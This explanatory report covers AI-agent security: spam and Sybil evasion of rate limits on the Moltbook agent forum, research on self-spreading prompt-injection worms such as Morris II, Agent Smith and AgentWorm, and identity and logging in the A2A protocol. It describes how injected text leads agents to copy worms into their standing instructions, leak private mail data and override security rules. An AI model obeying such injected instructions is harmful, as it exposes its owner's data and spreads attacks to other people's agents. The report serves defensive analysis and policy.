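Zenity's researchers ran into the site's main posting limit, which allowed a new account one post every two hours on its first day and one every 30 minutes after that. Moltbook also suspended accounts for repetitive posts, for 24 hours the first time and a week the second. Zerhoudi and colleagues dated four other controls from archived copies of the site's instruction files and compared activity before and after each.

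| Control | Date in 2026 | Rule | Change afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comment limit | 31 January | 100 comments a day, at least 20 seconds apart | None visible |
| New-account limit | 8 February | 3 posts, 20 comments and 1 new community in the first 24 hours | A new agent's average first-day actions fell from 33 to 4 |
| Cryptocurrency rule | 14 February | No promotion in the main community | Cryptocurrency posts there fell by 83% |
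| AI test | 25 February | Solve a maths puzzle before a post becomes visible | Daily posts rose by 160%, and the share flagged as spam rose from 8.3% to 15.6% |

The new-account limit had the clearest effect, nearly all of it on comments. Average first-day posts fell only from 3.78 to 3.57, still above the supposed maximum of three. The site evidently did not apply its limits to everyone. *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community* (2026) found one account with 6,384 posts in 15 days, although a limit of one every half hour would have allowed only 720. The busiest agent in Zerhoudi and colleagues' data acted 58,995 times, typically about a hundredth of a second apart.

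The cryptocurrency result is weaker than it looks. The number of cryptocurrency posts fell by 83%, but most of that came from a general drop in posting, since their share of posts in the main community only fell from 40.5% to 35.7%. The rule was also just a sentence in the skill file asking agents not to make such posts, which an operator running a spam script could ignore.

The AI test was a reverse CAPTCHA, a puzzle that a language model solves easily and a person finds slow. 10a Labs noted that people could get past it by hand or by passing the puzzle to a model. Even a perfect version would only have proved that a model was involved, and spammers use models too. The test may not have caused the rise in spam, because the site relaxed its rules on following other agents at the same time. Two thirds of posts were then stuck awaiting verification. If those stayed hidden, readers may have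 seen less spam than the totals suggest, but the study did not measure what agents saw.

The agents themselves did almost no moderation. Posts received 19,340 downvotes against about 3.2 million upvotes, and automated cryptocurrency posts made up 64.1% of posts in the main community over the 40 days. Direct intervention by the operator worked much better on the worst offenders. Li found that after the operator acted against the four accounts that had written 32% of the comments, their share dropped to 0.5%.

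### Why extra accounts defeat a rate limit

A per-account rate limit is simple to build. The server stores the time of each account's last post and rejects any new post that arrives with the same login token less than 30 minutes later. One account can therefore publish at most 48 posts a day.

At one post per account every half hour, an operator with 100 accounts can publish 4,800 posts a day. The limit therefore caps an operator's total output only if something restricts how many accounts the operator can open. Security researchers call this use of many false identities a Sybil attack. Zenity's team got around the limit by opening more accounts and waiting for them to pass their first day. 10a Labs recorded bursts of about 5,000 posts in a minute, which would have required about 5,000 accounts if the half-hour limit was working.

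The new-account limit had the same weakness. In the week before it, 24,478 new agents joined, compared with 68,629 in the week after. Each posted slightly less on its first day under the limit, but multiplying the number of agents by the average posts per agent gives a rise in first-day posts from roughly 93,000 to 245,000. This comparison exaggerates the growth because the site was offline for part of the week before the limit. However, total first-day activity, including comments, fell by about two thirds.

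At 48 posts a day each, the 1.5 million accounts in the exposed database could have published 72 million posts a day. If the limit had applied to each of the 17,000 owners instead of each account, the maximum would have been 816,000.

But that works only if the owners are different people. Moltbook's one-agent-per-person rule relied on email and X accounts, which are easy to create. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 99.99% of the 106,916 X accounts linked to agents controlled exactly one agent each, and concluded that there were no bot farms. That does not follow, because one person can open many X accounts. In their data, 71.1% of the linked accounts had no profile picture and no description. Some will have belonged to real people who joined X just to claim an agent, but Moltbook's check could not distinguish these from fake accounts.

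To enforce the limit, the site would have to tie each owner to something scarce, such as a phone number, a payment card, an official identity document or a deposit. A cryptographic credential from the agent's provider could also work if the provider limits how many each customer gets. If each account required a $5 deposit, refundable unless the owner used the account for spam, 1,000 accounts would require $5,000 in deposits. That would discourage a prankster, though perhaps not someone who expects to steal more than that.

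Even a rate limit that nobody could evade would mainly prevent flooding, because prompt injection can work with a single message if the right agent reads it. The spam on Moltbook may have offered some protection, since it pushed Zenity's posts out of the list of new posts within five to ten minutes, and more agents would have seen them on a forum with less spam.

### What stronger checks would cost

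Identity checks create a list of who owns which agent. Moltbook lost control of such a list, which held email addresses and X names, within four days of opening. Losing copies of owners' passports would have been far worse, and Moltbook was not equipped to protect them in January. A site can reduce this risk by having another company do the check and storing only the result, but owners then have to trust that company.

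Some people also have good reasons to keep their names off an agent that, for example, discusses their health or criticises their employer. A site could keep an owner's name on record but hide it from other users, which would protect the owner from strangers but not from a leak or a court order.

Requiring phone numbers and deposits would be a nuisance for hobbyists, and more so for a student or small developer who wants to run 20 agents to see how they interact. Limiting everyone to one agent would prevent that experiment. Allowing more agents for people who register a project would be fairer, although someone would have to review the applications.

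Researchers would also lose a source of data if the forum closed or went private. 10a Labs collected posts through an agent account, while Zerhoudi and colleagues used the site's public interface and published their data. Zenity was highly critical of the site's security but still valued it as a place to observe real attacks on agents. This loss is the easiest to avoid, because a site can restrict who posts and still let everyone read, after removing any passwords that agents have published by mistake.

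### A warning or a useful experiment

Simon Willison, whose blog post on the dangers Fortune (2026) cited, thought the site was the most likely candidate for a "Challenger disaster", a reference to the space shuttle lost in 1986 after managers ignored safety warnings. Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, at first marvelled at the site but later called it a dumpster fire and warned people not to run the software on their computers. On this view, ordinary people's agents should stay away from such forums. An agent that reads its owner's mail and can send messages already has two parts of the lethal trifecta, and the forum adds the third, untrusted text, every half hour.

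On a more generous reading, the worst confirmed failure had little to do with agents. Wiz traced it to a single database setting, a mistake it had also seen on other sites built with AI tools, and Moltbook's team fixed it the same night. Wiz treated the missing rate limits and identity checks as signs of a very young field and did not call for the forum to close. Nobody has shown that a prompt injection posted on Moltbook emptied a wallet or a mailbox.

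That last point is weaker than it sounds, because a theft from someone's home computer would leave no trace on the forum, and the owner might never connect the theft to Moltbook. The database flaw was also somewhat unusual. A stranger who can edit posts on a human forum can spread lies or scams, but Moltbook's readers were programs that might follow instructions in the edited posts.

The warning is right about agents that hold private data, and Zenity's experiment is the strongest evidence for it, but the warning does not justify closing the forum to every agent. Joel could let a separate agent post on Moltbook from a sandbox, with no access to his calendar, mail or saved passwords, and he would risk little beyond the cost of running it. The forum cannot enforce that arrangement because it has access only to an account and its posts, which don't show whether the same agent also reads Joel's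 mail. Joel or his provider would have to keep the posting agent separate from his private data.

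## Self-spreading prompts: how instructions pass from agent to agent

A self-spreading prompt is malicious text that includes an instruction to pass it on. An ordinary malicious post on Moltbook harms only the agents that read it, but every agent that obeys a self-spreading prompt exposes more agents, including some whose owners have never heard of the site where it began. Security researchers call such a prompt a worm, after the programs that copy themselves from one computer to the next. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) describes a different kind of worm, a program that uses a language model to work out how to break into each new machine. A self-spreading prompt doesn't need to break in, because it travels in messages that agents already read and write. The evidence on how well such prompts spread comes from laboratory tests isolated from the public's agents.

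### The first experiments, in 2024

Cohen, Bitton and Nassi (2024), in *Here Comes The AI Worm*, built an email assistant and attacked it with a prompt they called Morris II, after a worm that spread across the early internet in 1988. The assistant stored every email in a database. When it drafted a new one, it added the most relevant stored emails to the model's input.

Suppose Joel's agent stores his incoming email in a database and draws on it when drafting replies. An attacker sends Joel an email with instructions to copy its whole text into the reply and add private details from his other mail. Days later, while drafting a reply to Marta, the agent might retrieve that email and follow the instructions. Marta's agent would store the reply and could later do the same when writing to her contacts.

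The researchers loaded the assistant with 100 real emails from each of 20 employees of the energy company Enron and ran it on Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash. With 20 old emails in the model's input, about one in five of the replies and expanded drafts contained the worm and some private data. When the researchers passed the output from one employee's assistant to the next, the worm still copied itself and leaked data more than 90% of the time up to the eleventh handover, provided the assistant had retrieved it. However, the model had invented at least a quarter of the email addresses it listed in the stolen data.

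Cohen and colleagues called the attack "zero-click". As *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out, the term means only that Joel doesn't have to open an attachment or follow a link. For the attack to work, his software must still store, retrieve and process the email without asking him.

*Agent Smith* (Gu, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) tested spread on a much larger scale, simulating up to a million agents that chatted in random pairs and showed each other pictures from their albums. The researchers altered one picture, too slightly for a person to notice, so that agents kept choosing to show it and produced harmful text when they saw it. After 27 to 31 rounds, nearly all the agents had produced such text. The million-agent run started with the picture in 1,024 albums to save computing time, while smaller runs started with it in just one.

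This is weak evidence about messages between consumer agents, because the researchers tuned the picture to the small open models the agents ran on, and the written injections they tried for comparison infected no agents. Their mathematical analysis of how infection spreads has proved more useful than the demonstration.

*Prompt Infection* (Lee and Tiwari, 2024) studied teams of agents that work for one user. The first agent reads a document, and the others summarise, edit or write code from what it passes on. When each agent saw only part of the earlier conversation, an ordinary prompt injection often failed to get past the second agent, while one that copied itself could reach the whole team. GPT-4o recognised and ignored attacks more often than the older GPT-3.5. But when it followed one, it copied the text more accurately and did the harmful task more reliably, so overall the attacks tended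 to work better against the stronger model.

In another test, Lee and Tiwari simulated a town of 50 agents that talked in random pairs, and the prompt reached all of them in about 11 turns. Each agent rated its memories for importance and recalled only the top three, and the prompt included a request for the highest rating. Without that request, the agents stopped recalling the prompt and it died out after three turns.

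### Tests on agents that people use

The 2024 experiments used assistants and simulations that the researchers had built themselves. *AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested an attack on an unmodified copy of OpenClaw from March 2026. In each trial, a compromised agent in a shared chat tried to persuade another to save the worm in the file of standing instructions that OpenClaw loads at the start of every session. The compromised agent had up to three attempts, each lasting up to eight turns. A trial counted as a success only if the second agent saved the worm, carried out a harmful task after a restart, and then passed the worm on during ordinary conversation.

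| Model running the agent | Success on the first attempt | Success within three attempts |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 62% | 84% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 54% | 78% |
| GLM-5 | 48% | 56% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 46% | 56% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 22% | 40% |

The worm succeeded in 63% of 2,250 trials. It succeeded most often as a recommended skill (82%), and less often as text in the chat (55%) or a link to a web page (51%). Once it was in the standing instructions, it survived five restarts in all 90 trials where this was tested, and no agent removed it unprompted. Morris II, by comparison, depended on the assistant retrieving the right email.

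An adapted version of the attack also worked on Hermes Agent, succeeding in 57% of trials, compared with 91% for the skill route on OpenClaw with the same model. Hermes scans new skills for dangerous commands, so the researchers had to rewrite the harmful part. The scanner never flagged the request to pass the skill on, which was written in plain language.

Zha and Wang went further in *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026), sending a worm across three handovers between different open-source agent programs without adapting it to each. The worm hid in files that an agent reads on a schedule, like OpenClaw's heartbeat list, so the attacker didn't need to send a second message. They have withheld the programs' names and the detailed success rates while the developers work on fixes, so the paper shows that such a worm can cross between programs but not how often it would.

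Zhang and colleagues' percentages are probably higher than they would be in public. Their agents talked in a quiet test channel, but a real group chat has other messages and people who might notice a strange request to edit a settings file. None of the five models came from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, but four were among the ten most used with OpenClaw on OpenRouter, a service that sells access to many models. The results are therefore more relevant to people who run their own agents than to users of Muse or Dots.

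### The arithmetic of spread

Whether a worm dies out or keeps growing depends on how many new agents each compromised agent goes on to compromise. Call that number R:

R = m × k × p

Here m is the number of messages a compromised agent sends before someone cleans it, k is the number of agents that read each message, and p is the chance that a reader passes the prompt on. The spread dies out on average when R is below 1.

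Suppose a compromised agent posts twice on a forum before its owner notices, 30 agents read each post, and one reader in ten passes it on. Each compromised agent then leads to R = 2 × 30 × 0.1 = 6 more. The first generation has 6 agents, the second has 36, and the fifth has 7,776. These figures are invented but plausible, and the table shows how two restrictions would change them.

| Restriction | m | k | p | R | Agents compromised in total, on average, from one |
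|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 30 | 0.1 | 6 | Grows until few targets are left |
| Rate limit that halves posting | 1 | 30 | 0.1 | 3 | Grows until few targets are left |
| Filter that stops 90% | 2 | 30 | 0.01 | 0.6 | 2.5 |
| Both | 1 | 30 | 0.01 | 0.3 | 1.4 |

To stop the spread, a rate limit alone would have to cut posting more than sixfold, to fewer than one post for every three compromised agents, which would leave the forum nearly silent. A filter alone works if it stops more than 83% of the malicious messages. Showing each post to fewer than five agents also works on its own.

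In the Morris II experiment, each email had one reader, and about a fifth of the emails carried the worm onward. An infected assistant therefore infects one other on average (R = 1) if it writes to five different people before anyone cleans it. A busy person's assistant might do that in a morning. *Here Comes the AI Worm* (Cohen, 2025), a later version of the study, reports that each compromised assistant compromised 20 others within one to three days.

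Gu and colleagues derived the same threshold for their simulation. Let c be the share of agents that carry the picture, β the chance that a carrier infects the agent it questions, and γ the chance that a carrier loses the picture in a given round. Then

dc/dt = βc(1 − c)/2 − γc

The first term is halved because an agent asks the questions in only half its chats. A small c grows only if β is greater than 2γ. A carrier asks 1/(2γ) questions before it loses the picture, and each question has one listener, so R = β/(2γ). If R is above 1, the infected share settles at 1 − 1/R. The time needed to spread through a population grows only with the logarithm of its size. With β = 1 and no recovery, infecting a billion agents takes about 14 more rounds than infecting a million, so a larger network gives people little extra time to respond.

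The formula assumes that every agent is average, but on Moltbook a few accounts got most of the attention. Even with the 90% filter, an account that posted twice to 3,000 agent readers would compromise 60 others. If the agents that post to large audiences also read a lot, a worm can keep circulating among them even when the forum's average R is below 1.

It also treats the filter's success rate as fixed. An attacker can keep rewriting the prompt until more copies get through. If the filter then stopped only half the copies, R would return to 3.

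Finally, the formula treats each reader's response as independent of the others'. Agents that run on the same model tend to fall for the same wording, and agents behind the same filter tend to miss the same attack. A filter that stops 90% of attacks may stop nine out of ten wordings every time and never stop the tenth. An attacker would then need only the tenth wording, for which R would be 6, even though R would be 0 for the other nine.

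### Filters, paraphrasing, origin tags and quarantine

Researchers know much less about defences than about attacks. The research that Hossain and colleagues reviewed included 3.9 papers on attacks for every paper on defences.

Cohen and colleagues built a filter that compares each draft with the emails the model read before writing it. A draft that carries the worm repeats a long passage from those emails, which an ordinary reply rarely does. The filter caught every worm in the main test and raised a false alarm on 1.5% of harmless drafts. It also did well against attacks worded differently from those in its training data, but less well on a different archive of emails.

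Even with a false-alarm rate of 1.5%, most warnings could be false, because worms may be rare. If one draft in 10,000 carried a worm, the user would see about 150 false warnings for each real one, and would probably learn to click past them. Blocking suspicious drafts automatically would avoid this, but would also hold up some legitimate mail. Cohen and colleagues did not test the filter against attackers who knew how it worked. The filter looks for copied passages, so it would probably miss a worm that spreads as a short link or the name of a skill.

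**Paraphrasing.** A second model can rewrite each incoming message before the main agent reads it, in the hope of removing the attacker's exact wording. Agents in Zhang and colleagues' tests unintentionally did something similar when they passed the worm on in their own words, softening orders into suggestions and making the instructions vaguer. Chains of these reworded messages lasted 3.0 handovers on average, out of a possible five, compared with 4.8 for chains that passed on a skill.

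Deliberate paraphrasing might do better, but Zha and Wang built a system that searches for wordings that still work after being summarized. Like a filter, paraphrasing must also let ordinary requests through, so a politely worded harmful request would get through too. It also requires another model call for every message and may garble a time or an address.

**Origin tags.** Each message can carry a tag that shows the receiving agent who or what wrote it. Lee and Tiwari found that tags alone cut the success of attacks by only 5%. Another method, which inserts a special symbol to mark text written by agents, stopped every attack at first but let 76% through after the researchers adapted their prompt. Using both methods together stopped every attack the researchers tried, but they wrote those attacks by hand and warned that automatically generated ones might get through.

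A model can ignore a label that marks text as coming from outside, so Zha and Wang propose having ordinary software enforce it, much as Microsoft's labelling system does. Outside text keeps its label when an agent saves it, and the software never loads that text later as trusted instructions. An agent that has just read outside text also temporarily loses its riskier powers. They prove that a worm that must be saved, reread and acted on cannot complete that cycle if the software never loses a label. Deciding which powers are risky is difficult, because Joel's agent has to send an email after reading Marta's.

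**Quarantine** can mean isolating a suspect message or a suspect agent. Cohen and colleagues suggest that an assistant store only mail from known senders, or only mail that its user has sent or answered. Either rule would keep out a stranger's first email, but not a worm that arrived from Marta, whom Joel knows and answers. The assistant would also have less background to draw on when it writes.

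Isolating and cleaning compromised agents lowers m, but owners have to do it fast. Zhang and colleagues modelled 40,000 OpenClaw agents, each in contact with five others per cycle. When owners cleaned 5% of the compromised agents per cycle, about 95% of all agents ended up compromised. When they cleaned 50%, between 37% and 58% did, depending on the language model. By the same equations, stopping the worm would require owners to clean more than two thirds of compromised agents per cycle if the agents ran Kimi-K2.5, and more than four fifths if they ran MiniMax-M2.5.

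A sandbox can do this cleaning automatically by discarding changes when a session ends. OpenClaw's sandbox stopped the worm in every trial because the worm could no longer alter the agent's standing instructions. A sandbox probably wouldn't remove a prompt like Morris II, which is stored in emails, because an email assistant has to keep its mail.

Combining defences helps when one party controls every agent. *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) reports that four design changes to a six-agent system cut the success rate of injections from 31.2% to 4.2%, averaged over 14 attack routes. If p fell by the same proportion in the forum example, R would drop from 6 to about 0.8, only slightly below the threshold of 1 above which a prompt keeps spreading. But no single party could install the changes in thousands of strangers' agents.

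### Harm to other people's agents

The case for compulsory limits is that an unprotected agent can impose costs on people other than its owner. Suppose Joel's agent has a 10% chance of catching a worm this year, and cleaning up costs each victim $50. His expected loss is $5, so he has no financial reason to buy protection that costs $12 a year. But if his agent would infect six others that would otherwise have stayed clean, it also imposes an expected cost of $30 on their owners, so the protection is worth $35 to everyone together.

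When Zhang and colleagues restricted which commands OpenClaw could run, for example, the harmful task stopped working, but the share of agents that passed the worm on fell only from 76% to 70%. The restriction protected the owner from the tasks in this test but did almost nothing for anyone else. The owner would notice nothing wrong and have little reason to look for a worm. The filter that Cohen and colleagues built has a similar problem. It stops the sender's private data from leaking, but much of its benefit goes to the people who would have received the worm.

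Voluntary protection would also have to be very widespread. If a share s of agents used the 90% filter from the forum example, R would be 6 × (1 − 0.9s), which falls below 1 only when s exceeds 93%. Zhang and colleagues found 82 readable OpenClaw settings files on GitHub, and none turned on the sandbox. People who publish their settings may not be typical, but protection would have to be far more common among other users to reach 93% overall.

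One objection to compulsory measures is that they also burden careful users. An OpenClaw user complained that approving commands took 20 to 30 minutes a day, and turned the protection down. Another objection is that nobody can force a setting on software that people run at home. Both are good reasons to put the obligation on the operator of the channel where possible. A forum can filter every post before any agent reads it, which covers all its users at once and requires little of each. Reid and colleagues likewise look to public infrastructure and collective action to control organisations' agents on the open internet. An end-to-end encrypted messaging service cannot filter this way because it cannot read the messages.

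### Whether better models would be enough

The best argument against compulsion is that model developers may solve the problem first. If training made p small enough, worms would die out without anyone limiting which agents may communicate. The differences between models show that training matters. AgentWorm succeeded less than half as often against Kimi-K2.5 as against MiniMax-M2.5, and the attacks that Pirch and colleagues ran on OpenClaw worked far less often with GPT-5.5 than with Qwen3.5.

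The published transmission rates are still far too high for the argument to hold. Even Kimi-K2.5 passed the worm on in 55% of trials, which is higher than its 40% in the table because some agents refused the harmful task but still spread the prompt. In Zhang and colleagues' model, with five contacts per cycle and 5% of compromised agents cleaned, p would have to fall to about 1%. Faster cleaning or fewer contacts would raise that threshold, but at 55% and five contacts, each compromised agent would infect nearly three others in a single cycle.

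Security rules only partly protected the agent from the worm. When Zhang and colleagues added rules that OpenClaw users had published, general warnings reduced the worm's success rate from 65% to 55%, and explicit orders never to edit the settings files reduced it to 37%. The agent often read the rule and the worm in the same file and followed the worm's instructions, which were more specific.

A fair test of the argument would run a self-spreading prompt against the newest models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, with an attacker who adapts to each. These models might well do much better than the five in AgentWorm. But p depends on which models people use, and many people who run their own agents choose cheaper ones. If half the agents on a network were immune and the other half passed the worm on 60% of the time, the average would still be 30%.

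This matters more when more agents read each message. When Marta's agent emails Joel's about dinner, a worm can reach only one new agent, however many messages the two exchange. A post that 30 agents read is far more dangerous at the same p. The case for compulsory filtering is therefore strongest on forums and in large group chats, and much weaker for private exchanges between two people's agents.

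## The Agent2Agent protocol: identity, allowlists and logging

No forum operator filters private exchanges between two people's agents, so any identity checks, allowlists or logs have to come from the companies behind the agents or from a format both agents use. The format with the most backing is Agent2Agent (A2A), an open standard for giving another firm's agent a task and getting the result back.

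### Origin, governance and use

Google released A2A in April 2025 and two months later gave it to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts shared software projects. IBM merged a competing protocol into it that August, and the first stable version came out in March 2026. In August 2026 the project moved to the Agentic AI Foundation, which the Linux Foundation also hosts. According to the Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF’s open agentic stack* (2026), over 150 organisations, including direct competitors, back the standard.

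The Agentic AI Foundation has a governing board and a technical committee. The project's maintainers can change the specification, but no messages pass through them. They can't disconnect a misbehaving agent, just as the people who wrote the email standards can't close a mailbox.

An organization can also back a standard without using it. The Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026) reported working A2A deployments in several industries, mostly inside businesses. But Dougherty (2026), in *Talking to Agents with a2a (as a human!)*, wrote that usage was still low and that even advanced multi-agent systems usually ran on a single machine. Rijo (2026), in *Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)*, reported that 5 of 22 AI firms used it.

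The clearest consumer uses are on Chinese phones. Huawei uses A2A to connect Celia, its built-in assistant, to agents inside apps. In June 2026 WeChat, which has 1.4 billion users, started to accept commands from phone makers' assistants (Chang, 2026, *WeChat to take commands from AI assistants in major shift for Tencent*). About half of the phone maker Honor's active devices supported the feature that month, according to 华尔街见闻's *腾讯客服：微信正与华为、小米等多家手机厂商合作推出A2A助手功能*. When 爱范儿 tested it, the assistant could send text messages and start calls but could not send pictures or transfer money (*微信终于要给 AI 手机开门了*, 2026).

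In both cases the two agents work for the same person, the phone's owner. A friend who gets a WeChat message sent this way sees an ordinary message. There is very little public experience of A2A between agents that work for different members of the public.

### One exchange, step by step

Suppose the providers of Marta's and Joel's agents both support A2A, so the agents can arrange the dinner without email. Marta's agent first needs the agent card for Joel's agent, a file listing its name, skills and network address. A card usually sits at a fixed path on a web domain, which suits a company better than a private person. Joel has no domain, so his provider would have to publish a card for him.

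Marta's agent also has no public directory to look Joel up in. A2A Protocol's *agent discovery* allows for curated catalogues of agents but defines no standard way to search them. Joel would probably have to give Marta the address himself, so he would at least have chosen to be reachable.

Attackers can exploit the card itself. The second part of Ghumare's *A2A v1.0* (2026), a guide for developers, describes two kinds of attack that Palo Alto Networks identified. An attacker can copy a trusted card and change only the network address, so that tasks go to the attacker. An attacker can also hide a prompt injection in the card's descriptions, which the other agent's model reads before the two agents exchange any messages.

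Next, Marta's agent has to authenticate, or prove its identity. Joel's card lists the login methods his agent accepts, such as signing in with a Google account, and Marta's agent gets its credential separately, outside A2A. Joel's agent must check every request against the listed methods. However, specification.website's *A2A agent cards* lists the login methods as optional, along with the provider's name and the signature, so an agent with a valid card can accept requests from anyone and leave its provider unnamed. The sample server in the first part of Ghumare's *A2A v1.0* (2026) has authentication switched off, which is fine for a demonstration but risky for a developer who copies it.

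Marta's agent now sends its request, asking whether Joel is free on Tuesday or Thursday. Joel's agent can answer immediately or open a task, which has an identifier and a status such as "working", "completed" or "rejected". If it needs to know whether Marta is willing to eat closer to Joel's home, it sets the status to "input required" and waits for her agent's reply.

Another status, "authorisation required", pauses a task until a credential or an approval arrives. If a restaurant's agent required a deposit, it could pause the booking while Marta's agent asked her. But the *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* lets the calling agent get the authorisation from a person, another agent or a service, so the pause does not guarantee that a human decides.

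Once the agents have chosen Thursday, Joel's agent marks the task as completed and returns the result, such as a calendar entry. A completed task can't receive further messages. Marta's agent could have asked to cancel the task earlier, but the protocol doesn't guarantee that cancelling will work, since the other agent may already have acted.

The specification separates what an agent must do from what it should or may do. The last column of the table combines the "should" and "may" items.

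| Step | Who could refuse, limit or record | Required | Recommended or left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the card | Marta's provider can ignore unlisted agents; Joel's can record who fetched the card | Publishing a card | Signing the card, and checking the signature |
| Authentication | Joel's agent can turn away unknown callers | An encrypted connection, and a check of each request against the card's login rules | Having any login rules |
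| Sending the task | Joel's agent can reject the task or cap the number and size of requests | Checking the input and whether this caller has permission | Rate limits and size limits |
| Replies | Either agent can pause to ask its user; Marta's can try to cancel | Explaining what authorisation the task needs, unless the agents settled this beforehand | Whether a person gives the authorisation |
| Completion | Both sides can keep a record | Refusing further messages to a finished task | Audit trails, how long to keep data, and deletion on request |

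The strictest rules protect each caller's tasks from other callers. AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026) explains that an agent must check a caller's permission before running any query that might reveal whether a task exists. Without that rule, a stranger could guess task identifiers and learn that Joel had a dinner planned. But each provider decides what counts as permission, and the specification does not require limits on what two authorised agents may discuss.

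### Allowlists of counterparties

An allowlist can limit which agents Marta's agent contacts and which callers Joel's agent accepts tasks from. For businesses, AWS's *AGENTSEC06-BP03 Establish trust boundaries between agents* recommends listing exactly which callers may reach each agent and checking their identity in software. It warns against relying on the network alone, because an intruder who gets inside it could give orders to every agent there.

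A company knows which of its agents need to talk to each other, while a private person often wants to reach someone new. If Joel's agent answered only people in his address book, it would ignore a buyer for his car or an old friend with a new account until he approved them by hand.

A2A offers a way to soften this. An agent can publish a short public card and show a longer one to callers who have logged in, and the longer card can vary by caller. Joel's public card could offer strangers a single skill, proposing a meeting, and his agent would hold each proposal until he had seen it. Marta's agent, once logged in, could also ask which evenings he is free. Joel's agent would have to check the caller's permissions in ordinary software on every request, because a stranger could guess the name of a hidden skill.

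An allowlist lets through a worm that comes from a friend's agent, as does a rule that stores mail only from known senders. The allowlist still limits how far the worm can spread, and it gives Joel a short list of people to warn.

The allowlist also depends on how precisely a credential identifies the caller. Eon, a cloud data company, ran several of its own agents over A2A and found that the protocol did not carry the identity of the person who had asked the question (*What We Learned Putting A2A Into Production*, Agentic AI Foundation). If a hosted agent's credential identifies only the provider, Joel cannot allow Marta without also allowing every other customer of that provider, so the two companies would have to agree on a way to identify individual users.

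### What a valid credential proves

A signature on an agent card shows that the card hasn't changed since the holder of a particular key signed it. The owner signs with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. But the card itself may link to the public key, so an attacker can write a false card, sign it with a new private key, link to the matching public key, and pass the check. Marta's agent therefore has to confirm separately that the key belongs to Joel's provider. Ghumare treats this as a decision the developer has to make even when cards are signed.

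Agents that browse ordinary websites need a different way to identify themselves, because most sites have no A2A connection. Engineers from Cloudflare and Google have proposed a method called Web Bot Auth to the internet's main standards body. The agent's provider publishes a public key on its own domain, and the agent signs each web request. The signature covers at least the site's name and an expiry time. The site fetches the key and checks the signature. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent signs its requests this way. Before such signatures, a site had to rely mainly on the name a program gave for itself, which anyone can fake, or on lists of network addresses.

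The signature shows which company's software sent the request. It doesn't have to cover the text of a message, and it doesn't identify the customer the agent is working for. Someone running OpenClaw at home could create a key and publish it on a cheap domain, and their signature would be just as valid. A site could use it to recognise the same agent next time, but new keys are free, so a banned operator can return under a new one, as with Moltbook's fake accounts.

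Chan and colleagues have proposed credentials that carry more information. *IDs for AI Systems* (2024) suggests giving each running instance of a system its own identifier, since the same model may be serving thousands of people at once. The identifier could link to information such as the system's developer and the incidents it has been involved in. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) adds identity binding, which ties an agent's actions to a person or company that can be held responsible for them, and certification, in which someone vouches for how an agent behaves. Because knowing who caused harm doesn't repair it, the paper also proposes ways to report incidents and undo an agent's actions.

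These are designs, and much of what they need does not exist yet. Reid and colleagues also list agent identity standards among the missing pieces that other controls depend on. In February 2026, the US standards institute NIST published a concept paper on identity and authorisation for software and AI agents. NIST asked how existing login standards could identify an agent, limit what it may do and link its actions to a human. The paper focused on organisations, proposed a demonstration project and imposed no requirements.

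| Credential | What a valid one proves | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Web certificate | Marta's agent reached the domain it was looking for | Whether that domain belongs to Joel's provider |
| Signed agent card | Nobody altered the card after signing | Whether the signer is trustworthy |
| Login token | The caller holds a token for a particular account | Whether the account's owner wanted this message |
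| Web Bot Auth signature | Software with a certain provider's key sent the request | Which customer it was acting for |
| Identity binding | A particular person or company is linked to the agent | Whether someone else's instructions have taken it over |

Prompt injection defeats all five. Suppose Marta's agent reads a restaurant review containing hidden instructions, then asks Joel's agent for his home address and the dates he will be away. Joel's agent would correctly identify the caller as Marta's agent, because the certificate, token and signature are all genuine, but it would be wrong to comply.

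Identity checks are still useful after an agent causes a problem, because Joel can block it, tell Marta about the problem, and know whom to hold responsible if he loses money. This doesn't require every agent to display its owner's legal name. A provider could give Marta's agent a different identifier for each person or business it deals with and keep the link to her account private. Joel could recognise her agent each time, but he and the restaurant could not match their records to build a profile of her. The provider could still build one, as could anyone who stole its records.

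### What a log records, and who holds it

A log can hold metadata, content or both. Metadata covers which agent contacted which, when, about which task and with how much data. Content is what the agents wrote and any files they attached. Agentic Portal's *Enterprise Implementation of A2A* advises both sides to record task and session identifiers so that an investigator can match their logs. A2A Protocol's *Enterprise-Ready Features for A2A Agents* recommends audit trails of significant events, such as task creation or access to sensitive data.

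Marta's provider can log what her agent sent about the dinner, and Joel's can log what his agent received. If either company routes its traffic through a gateway (a checkpoint that applies rate limits and other rules), the gateway can log the messages too. A user who runs an agent at home may hold the only copy of that agent's log, and can delete or alter it. Two logs from independent companies are therefore better evidence in a dispute than one from either user.

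Even both logs together may not explain what went wrong. The protocol doesn't expose an agent's internal workings, so Marta's agent has no record of which files Joel's agent opened. Joel's agent may also have used other tools, each with its own log. Ghumare lists tracing a request across these layers as an unsolved problem for developers. Eon found that A2A didn't carry enough information about where an answer came from for a second person to check it.

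The specification doesn't set how many days providers should keep logs, or specify whether a provider's staff, an advertising department or an outside investigator may read them. Each provider decides these matters, subject to any legal duty to keep or delete records. The specification does recommend "appropriate" retention periods, a way for users to request deletion, and as little logging of personal information as possible. It forbids credentials and personal data in logs unless they are required and properly protected.

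A provider that turns logging off may still keep the content of conversations. A2A allows a caller to request a task's results, and sometimes its earlier messages, hours later, so the agent it called has to store them. A promise not to log conversations therefore does little unless it also covers these stored tasks.

### The arithmetic of logging

Suppose a provider has a million agents, and each sends 200 messages a day. If a message averages 4 kilobytes, roughly a page or two of plain text, the agents produce 800 gigabytes a day, or 144 terabytes over 180 days. At 2 cents per gigabyte a month, close to the list price of ordinary cloud storage, storing all 144 terabytes costs about $2,900 a month, or less than a third of a cent per agent.

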